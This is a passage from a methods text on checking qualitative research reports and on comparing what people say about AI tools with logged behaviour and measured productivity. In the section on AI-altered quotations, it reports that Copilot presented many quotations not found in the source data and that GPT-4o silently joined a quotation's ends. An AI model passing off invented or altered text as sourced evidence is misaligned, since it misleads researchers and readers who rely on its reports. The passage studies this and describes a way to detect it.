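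According to GAO's *Report Content*, auditors should relate the instances they found to the number of cases they examined, which would mean writing "one of twelve nurses" instead of "staff felt". GAO also describes referencing, in which an experienced auditor who is independent of the audit checks the report before publication. The auditor confirms that the facts, figures and dates are correct, that the evidence on file supports the findings, and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. GAO suggests referencing as one way to make a report accurate but does not require it.

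A hospital can copy this procedure. A colleague who did not work on the study writes beside each factual statement in the draft the data file and column, or the interview and line numbers, that support it. The report's writers then correct or delete any statement that has no source beside it. At three minutes per statement, checking a report with 150 statements takes about a working day.

### Traceability against confidentiality

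The details that help a checker find a passage also help a manager work out who said it. Each ward in the invented hospital has fifteen nurses. If a report attributes a remark to "a senior nurse" on a named ward, perhaps three people fit that description. Adding that the nurse works nights, or referring to the nurse as "he", might narrow it to one person.

Participant codes increase the risk of identification because they link everything one person said. One quotation from N04 might reveal that she looks after lung patients, another that she trained abroad, and a third that she once reported a colleague. None of these details identifies her by itself, but her colleagues could recognise her from the combination.

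Abu Assab and colleagues removed names and identifying details from their transcripts, but their article describes some speakers by specialty and exact years in practice, and another by profession, type of hospital and city. The interviews took place at only eight institutions, so coworkers may recognise some speakers. One nurse described how hard it is to question a doctor's order that follows an AI recommendation, and she might not want her superiors to know she said so.

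The researchers also deleted the recordings once they had checked the transcripts. This keeps people's voices private, but nobody can check a doubtful passage against the audio any more. English-speaking readers must rely on translation as well for the 17 interviews that took place in Arabic.

A hospital can publish less detail than it keeps on file. The public report attributes a statement to "a nurse", while the file holds the participant code and line numbers, which the independent checker sees under a promise of confidentiality. Someone outside the nurses' line of management keeps the list that connects codes to names. The report could also leave out participant codes, so that readers cannot combine quotes to build a profile of one person. Readers then cannot count how many people are quoted, so the report should give the number of participants behind each claim.

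Readers can check a report's statements most fully when researchers publish whole transcripts. *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) describes 1,250 interviews that Anthropic's AI conducted with professionals about their work, and Anthropic released the transcripts with the participants' consent. The article labels its quotations by occupation only, but anyone can search the transcripts for them. The percentages are harder to trace. For example, the article reports that 69% of the general sample mentioned social stigma around using AI at work, but it does not define what counted as a mention, and an AI tool did the counting.

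Anthropic recruited these people through online work platforms, so their employers had no list of who took part. A hospital's managers usually know which twelve nurses gave interviews, so removing names from the transcripts would not protect the nurses.

### Quotations that AI models alter or invent

Researchers increasingly ask language models to code transcripts and pick out quotations. Kempny, Frings and colleagues (2026), in *The use and methodological reporting of large language models in qualitative research*, reviewed 75 studies published up to May 2025. People verified the model's output in 97% of the studies, but 75% reported none of the model's settings and 13% gave no details of its instructions, so other researchers could not repeat the analysis.

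Jowsey, Stapleton and colleagues (2025), in *Frankenstein, thematic analysis and generative artificial intelligence*, tested how often a model's quotations are real. They took five published health studies whose authors had also released their data. In September 2024 they gave each dataset to Microsoft's Copilot, with a single instruction to write a complete thematic analysis with supporting quotations in at most 800 words. They then searched the data for every quotation, first whole, then by keywords and by runs of three consecutive words. They applied the same test to the quotations in the five published papers.

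| Average share of quotations | Copilot | Published papers |
|---|---|---|
| Word for word | 36.0% | 79.1% |
| Altered, with the same message | 6.5% | 6.2% |
| Not in the data | 57.5% | 14.8% |

The averages imply that 33 of Copilot's 58 quotations across the five datasets were not in the data. All 14 quotations from one dataset were genuine, so three quarters of those from the other four (33 of 44) were fabricated.

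The figure for the published papers is probably too high, because one team had released only 15 of its 54 interviews and the quotations that could not be found may come from the rest. But a paper with a complete dataset also contained quotations that Jowsey and colleagues could not find, and its authors did not reply when asked about them. In another quotation from that paper, a health worker recommends cleaning used masks, but the transcript does not mention this. Researchers who work without AI therefore need to check their quotations too.

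Jowsey and colleagues' own article contains a statement that doesn't match its source. The results section gives Copilot's rates as 9.3% for altered quotations and 44.5% for invented ones, but the table lists those numbers as standard deviations, which measure how much the five datasets differ. The averages are 6.5% and 57.5%. An independent checker who compared the sentence with the table would have caught the mistake quickly.

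De Paoli (2025), in *Can machines perform a qualitative data analysis?*, objected that the test had overloaded the model. He repeated the analysis of one of the five datasets, interviews about parenting with traits of borderline personality disorder, using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It coded one interview at a time and grouped the codes into themes in later steps. Copilot had produced eight quotations from this dataset, seven of them invented. GPT-4o produced 273. De Paoli checked 21 of these against the data and found them all, although the model had shortened four.

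The contrast shows that how researchers use a model matters a great deal, though the two tests also used different systems. Neither rate should be applied to a 2026 model, because both systems are much older. The sample was also small. If one in eight of the 273 quotations were invented, a random sample of 21 would miss all the invented ones about 5% of the time.

The shortened quotations are a subtler problem. In one, a practitioner complained that the group programme never had any childcare "or school holidays or whatever", broke off, and then added that "we need to be able to provide". GPT-4o joined the two ends without marking the cut, so the speaker seems to complain that "there's never any childcare we need to be able to provide". De Paoli compares this to the trimming researchers do when writing up results, but a careful author would mark the gap because the speaker never said the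 joined sentence.

A genuine quotation can also be bad evidence. The blinded comparison *Large language models for thematic analysis in healthcare research* tested three models against human analysts. On average, 1.2% of the passages that the models coded did not support the code. Including passages where the model had coded the researcher's words as evidence raised the rate to 8.6%, and adding passages that only partly supported their code raised it to 12.4%.

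In *Attitudes and Willingness to Participate in Drug Clinical Trials*, a study of cancer patients, the researchers first let two models paraphrase, which made quotations hard to verify, so they rewrote the instruction to require exact words. In *Deductively coding psychosocial autopsy interview data*, a model's summaries referred back to the original interviews so that researchers could check them. Invented content was rare but serious, and it often copied the sentence patterns of the examples in the instructions, so checkers should compare suspicious passages with those examples as well as with the transcripts.

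In *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) used ordinary software to record which interview segment each code came from, so the language model could not invent a reference. They divided Danish interviews into segments of two questions and two answers. The model wrote codes for each segment, with a reason for every code, and later assigned the codes to themes. It ran on their own computers, which kept the interviews off outside servers. In a test on held-out interviews, the codes covered about as much as those of human analysts, but the themes were fewer and broader. The stored link guarantees that a segment exists, but a person still has to read it to judge whether the code fits.

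### Searching the transcript for each quotation

A short program can check the quotations in a report, whether a person or a model selected them. It needs no AI, and it works in four steps:

1. **Normalise.** Convert the quotation and the transcript to lower case, remove punctuation and extra spaces, and join words that run across line breaks, while keeping a record of the original line numbers.
2. **Search.** Look for the whole quotation. If it is missing, look for its longest pieces.
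3. **Return the place.** Report the interview, the line numbers and the speaker.
4. **Flag.** Mark every quotation that the program found only in pieces, found in several places or did not find.

If a model quotes N04 as "He was eating his supper so I didn't ring", without the comma and with a different apostrophe, normalising removes both differences and the program returns the first lines of the passage at 112–114. If the model instead gives "He was eating his supper. I wrote down that I'd been to look", the program finds two pieces with a gap between them. A person who looks at the gap sees that the model has cut "so I didn't ring", the reason the passage matters.

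Because the search returns the speaker, it can catch interviewers' questions that a model has treated as answers. It cannot catch a misreading. If a nurse says, "I wouldn't say I trust it", a search for "I trust it" succeeds. Removing punctuation makes some of these errors harder to see, because "You trust it?" and "You trust it." become identical. The cardiologist's remark in Jordan would also pass, since the quotation may be exact and only the comment about a metaphor is wrong. Somebody therefore has to read the lines around every quotation in the report.

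The search can also flag genuine quotations, for example when a transcriber has corrected the grammar or the report quotes a slightly different translation from the one on file. A person should therefore check each flagged quotation and remove it from the report if they can't find it.

### Objections to audit-style checking

Some qualitative researchers think this kind of checking reflects a misunderstanding of their work. Jowsey and colleagues recount that leading social scientists have warned that checklists such as COREQ make research rigid and can even reduce transparency. The sport researchers Andrew Sparkes and Brett Smith called devotion to procedure "methodolatry". Critics distinguish "small q" research, which uses interviews within a procedural, often medical, framework, from "Big Q" research, in which the researcher's values and interpretation are part of the method. Good Big Q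 researchers may read the same transcript differently, like the two coders in the Danish clinic study, who sought no consensus, so a check based on agreement counts against them. Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, published their own reporting guidelines for such work in 2024.

Counting how many interviewees mention a theme can mislead, because interviewers do not ask everyone exactly the same questions. A nurse who never mentions protecting herself may do it every night. "One of twelve nurses described" is accurate, but a manager may wrongly conclude that the other eleven do not do it. N04, the nurse who described it, may have been the only one willing to admit it. A checker who deleted every theme that only one person mentioned would remove the accounts that are hardest to obtain. A researcher who suspects that others held back can keep the theme, give the number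 and explain why their silence proves little.

The objection is much weaker against checking quotations, because whether N04 spoke the printed words does not depend on a researcher's beliefs about interpretation. Jowsey and colleagues take the criticism of checklists seriously, but they still compared every quotation with the data.

Language models have intensified the dispute. De Paoli describes an open letter, with over 400 signatories, in which Jowsey, Braun, Clarke and two others argue that qualitative research should remain a human practice because AI cannot make meaning. He replies that researchers should test whether people and models together can produce a good enough analysis. *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline* (Fehring, Frings and colleagues, 2025) describes plans for a version of COREQ for studies that use language models. This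 would lengthen a checklist that some critics already consider too rigid, so they are unlikely to welcome it.

A hospital can check a report on its ward score without first settling this dispute. The independent colleague can correct wrong words, speakers and numbers. If the colleague only interprets a passage differently, the authors can keep their interpretation and print the colleague's beside it.

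## Comparing stated trust and use with behaviour

Even if a hospital knows which nurse said "I trust the score", it may not know whether she follows the score. To find out, researchers compare what people say with records of what they did. Most of these comparisons come from laboratories, because a simulator or an online test can log every decision and the researchers know which advice was right.

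### Trust scores and reliance across people

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both trust and reliance and found that the average correlation between them across people was "quite low". Some researchers treat reliance as a measure of trust, or expect trust scores to predict reliance. Both practices assume that people who trust a tool more also rely on it more.

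Patton's doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (2023), lists 25 correlations between trust and reliance. Questionnaires measured trust, and reliance meant switching an automated system on or agreeing with its advice. The correlations range from −0.23 to 0.71. Their average is 0.15, which corresponds to trust explaining about 2% of the variance in reliance.

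Suppose the correlation on the invented ward is 0.15, and the hospital divides its 60 nurses into a more trusting half and a less trusting half. About 16 of the 30 more trusting nurses would also be in the half that follows the score more often, compared with 15 if trust and behaviour were unrelated.

The extreme values come from very small experiments, 0.71 from one with six people and −0.23 from one with 18. With six people, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.97. But the 15 correlations from samples of more than 50 people still run from −0.22 to 0.45, so the link probably does vary between tasks. (Patton calls the average weighted, but 0.15 is the plain average of the listed values. Weighting by sample size gives about 0.165.)

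Patton found a somewhat stronger link between trust and where people look. Those who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That figure comes from only three correlations in two studies, one of which had six participants.

### Aviators, clinicians and students

Three recent experiments measured trust and behaviour in the same people. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested 17 US Army aviators in a simulator. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators simultaneously tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications. They could hand any task to automation at any time, or accept a prompt to do so when their performance dropped. The software logged how long the automation was on.

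The aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general trust in automation beforehand and Jian and colleagues' twelve-item trust scale after every trial. Neither score predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted or whether they accepted prompts. The task and their workload were better predictors. They handed tracking and resource management over to the automation more often than the other two tasks, and they accepted more prompts when they rated their workload as high. They used the automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% accurate.

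Ranes and colleagues call this a "belief-behavior gap", but acknowledge that their sample is small. With 17 people, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. If the real correlation were 0.15, a study of this size would detect it about one time in eleven, and it would take roughly 350 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The four trials per aviator add some information, but not nearly enough to make up for the small sample. The result is therefore consistent with Patton's average, but also with a considerably stronger link.

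In the pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (October 2026), 68 nurses and physicians each reviewed 21 invented cases with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The recommendation was correct in 10 cases and deliberately wrong in 11. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. They then learned whether it had been correct.

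The average of the three ratings was about 0.77 points lower for wrong advice than for correct advice, after adjustment for other differences. Participants also accepted wrong advice less often, in 374 of 748 decisions (50%), compared with 568 of 680 (84%) for correct advice. A hospital with only the ratings would know that participants sensed a difference, but not that they still accepted half of the wrong advice.

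The researchers counted 50 missing decisions as rejections. Leaving these out gives 52% and 87%, which hardly changes the results. A more serious limitation is that participants made the decision and gave the ratings on the same screen, so some may have adjusted their ratings to match the decision they had just made. The researchers also did not test whether participants tended to reject the recommendations they rated low.

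Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first of four experiments, 123 undergraduates answered thirty questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. During the first four discussions, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each discussion.

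In the fifth discussion, the assistant always argued against the student's answer to a question the student had been very unsure about. Afterwards the students rated how likely they would be to follow its advice in a real situation.

| Assistant's record in the first four discussions | Likelihood of following its advice (1 to 7) | Students who adopted its answer in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 4.1 | 95% |
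| Right half the time | 3.9 | 80% |
| Always wrong | 2.5 | 61% |

The three assistants ranked in the same order by rating as by the students' behaviour. However, it would be hard to guess from the 2.5 alone that most of those students had just followed the assistant's advice.

Some students would have changed their answer anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − c) / 2, where c is the student's confidence in the first answer, so it ranges from zero for a student who is certain to one half for a student with no idea. Average confidence was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%, well below the observed switching rate of 61%.

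The students' uncertainty probably explains much of the remaining gap. In the fourth discussion, about a question they had felt sure of, only 35% of those who disagreed with the always-wrong assistant adopted its answer. The rating was also about "a real situation", and someone may reasonably follow a poor adviser on a physics puzzle but not on a medical decision.

Students could learn from the assistant's record only because they were told the correct answers. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues found that people without this feedback followed the always-wrong assistant 48% of the time and the always-right one 38% of the time. Nurses often learn late, or never, whether an alert was justified.

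### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

Two things can be more closely related than the scores that measure them. Suppose that each score is a person's true value plus random error. The score's reliability is the share of its variance that comes from the true values. Random errors don't change how the two scores vary together, but they increase the spread of each, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the trust score × reliability of the behaviour score).

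Trust scales usually have high reliability. In the pilot study, the alphas of the three-item scale ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 across the cases. Records of behaviour are often much noisier, because researchers observe only a few decisions per person.

Suppose the nurses on the ward follow the score 60% of the time on average, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the hospital logs ten alerts per nurse, chance differences in which alerts each nurse gets will spread the logged rates about as much as the real differences between nurses do, so the reliability is about 0.5. With forty alerts per nurse, it would be about 0.8.

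Dividing by the square root reverses the shrinkage. With reliabilities of 0.9 for trust and 0.5 for behaviour, Patton's average becomes

0.15 / √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.15 / 0.67 = 0.22.

If correcting for random measurement error raised the correlation to 0.22, trust would account for about 5% of the differences in reliance instead of 2%. Patton does not list the reliabilities of the measures, so 0.22 is an illustration, not an estimate for those studies. For the corrected correlation to reach 0.5, the reliability of the behaviour score would have to be as low as 0.1, meaning 90% of the variance in recorded behaviour would be noise. Random error therefore probably hides part of the link between trust and reliance, but it is unlikely to hide a strong one.

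### Compulsory use

If managers require every nurse to act on the score, nearly all of them do, which leaves little variation in behaviour for trust to explain. Suppose 57 of the 60 nurses call the doctor whenever the score reaches 7 and three do not. Even if those three trust the score least, the correlation between trust and calling cannot exceed about 0.47.

A weak correlation on such a ward does not show that trust is unimportant, because trust might still affect behaviour the rule does not cover, such as how soon a nurse looks at an alert, and might matter again once the rule lapsed. The aviators were free to leave the automation off, so compulsion cannot explain their results.

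### Differences between people and changes within a person

Patton's average describes whether nurses who trust the score more than their colleagues also follow it more. A hospital may care more about whether each nurse follows the score more in the cases where she trusts it more, and either relationship can hold without the other.

Suppose one nurse rates her trust in individual alerts between 5 and 7, while another, who is sparing with high marks, rates hers between 1 and 3. Each follows the 60% of alerts she rates highest and overrides the rest. Each nurse's ratings predict her own decisions perfectly, but the difference between their average ratings, 6 and 2, doesn't correspond to any difference in how much they rely on the alerts.

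Patton also looked at experiments that varied the accuracy of the automation. Trust and reliance consistently rose and fell together in these experiments. The changes in accuracy were large enough to affect both, whatever the participants' rating habits.

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) found a different pattern in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Eighty online workers judged whether each of 300 images was mostly blue or mostly orange. They gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and could then change their answer. The aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for half of the workers and fell from 100% to 50% for the other half. Every ten images, the workers rated on a slider how far they could trust the aid.

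Trust stayed about the same in both groups. However, when participants disagreed with the aid, they switched to its answer slightly more often as it improved and slightly less often as it got worse. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

People may have noticed the change in accuracy without rating the aid differently, but the same result could occur even if nobody noticed. An aid that is always right disagrees with people only when they are wrong, which may often be on images they were unsure about and willing to reconsider. An aid that is right half the time also contradicts many answers they feel sure of. The rate of switching could therefore change with the aid's accuracy even if people's attitude to the aid stayed the same.

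Reliance can also change less than trust. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, only one of which deliberately introduced AI errors. In that experiment, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. If nurses' trust in a tool dropped after a well-publicised mistake, a hospital could not assume that their reliance on it had dropped as much.

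One reason for the mismatch is that people weigh their trust in a tool against their confidence in themselves. In three experiments by Patton, on managing a warehouse and on detecting hostile ships, people used automation more when they trusted it more and themselves less. If two nurses both rate their trust in the ward score at 5, but one rates her own judgement at 6 and the other at 3, the second is more likely to follow the score. A survey that measures only trust would miss this difference.

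### Stated intention and logged use

The experiments above give some reason for caution about acceptance models' assumption that people who intend to use a tool will go on to use it. The students' rating of how likely they were to follow the assistant, a stated intention, ranked the groups correctly but suggested far less reliance than the students had shown. Ranes and colleagues also found that how often aviators said they used automation did not predict how much they used it in the simulator. However, the aviators had reported on their use of automated technology in general, not the simulator's.

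A hospital can run a fairer test by matching each nurse's stated intention to her entries in the usage log. For example, it could ask its sixty nurses just after training whether they will open the ward score at every round, then check the log three months later.

| | Opened it at most rounds | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Said they would (45 nurses) | 27 | 18 |
| Said they would not (15 nurses) | 3 | 12 |

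Sixty per cent of those who intended to use the score did so, compared with 20% of the others, and the correlation between intention and use is about 0.35. Intention therefore predicts use, but a manager who planned for 45 regular users because 45 people intended to use the score would get only 30. A report should give both the correlation, which shows whether people who intend to use a tool are more likely to do so, and the total numbers of intended and actual users, which show whether intentions overstate use.

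The question and the log must also refer to the same thing. What the Dutch users said about a version of their software that did not yet exist could not be checked against any log. A better survey item names the tool, the action and the period, such as "In the next three months, I will open the score at every round." The hospital should ask it before nurses start using the score. If it asks later, many nurses will describe what they already do, and the correlation between their answers and the log will overstate how well the question predicts use.

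Logs also contain errors. They omit people who read a result that a colleague has opened, and they record use when a nurse opens a score because the software requires it but never looks at the number. When answers and logs disagree, researchers need to check both before concluding that the respondent's answer is wrong.

### The Anthropic Interviewer study

In December 2025, Anthropic compared interviews, in which professionals told its AI interviewer about their work, with earlier records of how people use Claude. It sorted uses into augmentation, where the AI works with a person on a task, and automation, where the AI does the task directly. Of the people interviewed, 65% described the AI's main role as augmentation and 35% as automation. In the chat records, 47% of tasks were augmentation and 49% automation, and the rest were unclassified.

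Anthropic offers several explanations for why professionals described their use of Claude as more collaborative than it appeared in chat records. The people interviewed may differ from those whose chats it analysed. Users may rework Claude's output after the chat ends, so a task looks more automated in the records than it was. They may also use other companies' AI products for other tasks. In all three cases, the professionals could still have described their work accurately. The other explanations are that people's accounts differ from what they do, and that they see their use as more collaborative than their chats suggest.

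The percentages also count different things, which could account for the whole gap. The 65% is a share of people, and the 47% is a share of tasks. Suppose that everyone brings the same number of tasks to the AI. If the 65% who call their use mainly augmentation use it that way for 60% of their tasks, and the other 35% do so for 23% of theirs, the overall share is

0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 23% = 47%.

Everyone in this example has described their own use correctly. Heavy users could also shift the figure, because someone with a hundred chats counts a hundred times in the records but only once in the interviews.

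The 18-point gap is therefore poor evidence that professionals misjudge or misreport how they work. The interviews with creative professionals are better evidence, because all 125 said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many then described times when the AI had made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". That figure is also self-reported, but artists who want to seem in control have little reason to exaggerate the AI's share.

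Anthropic warns that interview answers may reflect what people aspire to or think acceptable. Linking each person's answers to their own usage data, as Anthropic did for a later survey, would ensure that both cover the same people, and counting tasks for each person would put both in the same units. Even then, the records would miss work done with other products or after the chat.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

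Even a perfect correlation between trust and reliance would not show that professionals rely on a tool appropriately, since they might still follow it when it is wrong. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers need to know whether each piece of advice was right and, ideally, what the person would have decided without it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore answered first, then saw the advice and gave a final answer.

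Suppose a nurse works through 100 written cases this way, deciding in each whether to call a doctor. Her first answers are right in 70 cases and the tool's advice is right in 80.

| Her first answer | The tool's advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |

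Her final answers are right in 77 cases, so the advice helped her, though she would have done better by copying the tool every time. She agrees with the tool in 83 cases, but this is a poor measure of her reliance because she had already reached the same answer in 70 of them.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures in 2023 that use only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

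relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice = 10 / 20 = 50%

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice = 7 / 10 = 70%.

The nurse resists bad advice fairly well but ignores half of the good advice that could have corrected her. Researchers have to report both measures, because a nurse who always gave in to the tool would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance. She would also be right in 80 cases, three more than the nurse in the example. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review misprints the formula for relative self-reliance, so that it always equals 1.)

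Older measures of over-reliance are harder to compare, since researchers divide by different totals. The same nurse gets three very different results.

| Over-reliance counted as | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers among all cases with wrong advice | 13 / 20 | 65% |
| Right first answers abandoned, among those that met wrong advice | 3 / 10 | 30% |
| Right first answers abandoned, among all cases where she and the tool differed | 3 / 30 | 10% |

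The 50% in the pilot study of nurses and physicians is the same kind of figure as the 65% here. Participants saw the advice before they answered, so some may have accepted wrong advice that matched a mistake they would have made anyway. These mistakes are still bad for the patient, but warning staff about over-reliance would not correct them.

When people give a number instead of choosing between two options, researchers can use the weight of advice:

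weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |advice − first estimate|.

If a nurse first puts a patient's risk at 20%, the tool estimates 60% and she settles on 30%, the weight of advice is 10 / 40, or 0.25, meaning she moved a quarter of the way to the tool's estimate. The weight does not show whether she moved the right amount, which depends on how accurate she and the tool usually are.

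Relative self-reliance is hard to measure when a tool is seldom wrong. The nurse's 70% is based on only ten cases and has a 95% interval from about 40% to 89%. Researchers can plant more wrong advice, as in the pilot study, but participants who see the tool fail in half the cases may become warier than they would be on the ward. Answering before they see the advice may also change how people take it, since they have already committed to an opinion.

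The measures are also harder to apply on a real ward, because the record seldom shows what the nurse thought before she saw the score, and the right answer may be impossible to know. If she calls the doctor and timely treatment prevents the patient from deteriorating, the alert looks like a false alarm in the data. A hospital can avoid this by building test cases from past patients' records, ending each record before anyone intervened and using only patients whose later course shows whether a call was needed. Nurses will probably be less hurried when taking such a test at a desk than when working a night shift.

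## Comparing perceived benefit with measured benefit

Professionals may follow a tool at the right moments and still misjudge how much it helps them. Organisations often have only their opinion to go on, because asking people how much time a tool saves is much easier than timing their work. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of 38,375 American adults. A third of the workers use AI at least monthly and say it saves them an hour or more a week. The 9% who report eight hours or more account for over half of all the reported hours saved, so the total depends heavily on how well this small group can compare a real week with an imagined one without AI.

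### Developers who felt faster and were slower

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested such estimates in a randomised trial. The trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. They received $150 an hour.

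Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and recorded how long each took. At the end they estimated how much AI had changed the time they needed. The question gave examples of a speed-up, a slowdown and no change, so leading wording can't explain their answers.

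| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers' forecast implies 76 minutes with AI, their later estimate implies 80, and the measured effect implies 119. The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the evidence for a slowdown is moderate. The evidence that developers misjudged the effect is stronger, because even if the slowdown were only 2%, their later estimate would be 22 percentage points too optimistic.

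The developers were wrong about the direction of AI's overall effect on their speed, but they judged other things well. They reported their own task times, and Becker and colleagues checked these against screen recordings. On the same tasks, the slowdown was 25% when measured from the recordings and 24% when measured from the developers' reports. Forecast and actual times correlated at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Developers also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had predicted the largest savings.

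Developers knew they were in an experiment, and several said this sometimes led them to use AI unproductively. That may have caused part of the slowdown, but it doesn't explain the mistaken estimate, because the question at the end was about the tasks in the experiment. The developers also had deep knowledge of their large, old projects, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that the slowdown applies to most developers or to later tools.

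### Why the next trial gave no reliable figure

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial. Their tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers' tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

In February 2026, METR (2026) called these data an unreliable signal of the current effect. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. Some developers also worked on something else while several AI agents ran at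 once, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

A trial can understate the benefit of AI if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI cuts two of them to 12 minutes each and saves 5% on the other eight, which reduces the total from 1,200 minutes to 936, a saving of 22%. If the developer keeps the two 12-minute tasks out of the trial, researchers will measure a saving of 5%.

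METR therefore considers its raw estimates a probable lower bound and judges that AI speeds up developers more in early 2026 than it did a year earlier. It bases this judgement partly on conversations with participants, a kind of evidence that its first trial had shown to be fallible. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data, roughly adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speed-up of about 20%, using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

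Records of output suggest larger gains since then. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher there gets done, though others at METR disagree. The inference assumes that a line of code is as good and concise as it used to be, and Becker and colleagues had avoided such measures because AI can make code longer without making it do more. Even so, the 19% slowdown clearly describes an earlier generation of tools. The trial is still useful evidence of how badly experienced people can misjudge a tool's effect on their own work.

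### Speed and value

People who use AI also change what they do, so "How much does it help?" has several correct answers. METR (May 2026) describes an engineer who splits an eight-hour day between documents and code changes. AI halves the time for a code change but doesn't speed up work on documents.

| | Hours per item before AI | Hours per item with AI | Items per day before AI | Items per day with AI |
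|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

The work the engineer did in a day before AI took 8 hours and would now take 6, a gain of 8 / 6 − 1 = 33%. The work the engineer does in a day with AI takes 8 hours and would have taken 12 without it, a gain of 50%. If the engineer divides the day sensibly, the gain in value lies between these two figures. For example, if value is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises 41%, from 4 to 5.7.

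The figures move further apart as AI gets better at some tasks. If a code change took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, the same formula gives gains of 67% on the old work, 124% in value and 200% on the new work. METR calls work that people do only because AI has made it quick "Cadillac tasks". Suppose an academic spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken thirty times as long without AI. Without AI, the whole week's work would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times as long, but the research may have benefited very little.

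Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The median answer on speed was that AI made them three times as fast, while the medians for three questions on value were between 1.4 and 2 times. For the value questions, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the third, but the two sets of answers differed noticeably.

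About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and about 70% of participants received payment. People who have thought a lot about AI or hold unusual views on it may have been more willing to finish a long questionnaire.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that they knew about the earlier trial and adjusted their answers to account for it. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less with their work. Staff may also have responded at a much higher rate, so people with little gain to report were less likely to be missing from that group.

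METR also examined the seven respondents who reported gains of ten times or more on at least two value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It doubted two others because their descriptions did not match what it knew of AI agents, and it had too little information to judge two more. The seventh seemed to have agents doing a lot of productive work, but METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. Because seven people hardly affect a median among 349, the check is more informative about extreme answers than about typical ones.

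Respondents also put the gain in value for March 2025 at a median of 1.3 times. METR notes that this is consistent with what the developers in its first trial expected at about that time. Those developers were actually slower, which suggests that different surveys can agree because people share a mistaken belief. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey with an experiment on the same people and the same measure, so it is not known how much surveys usually overstate the gain.

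### Dutch users who could not tell

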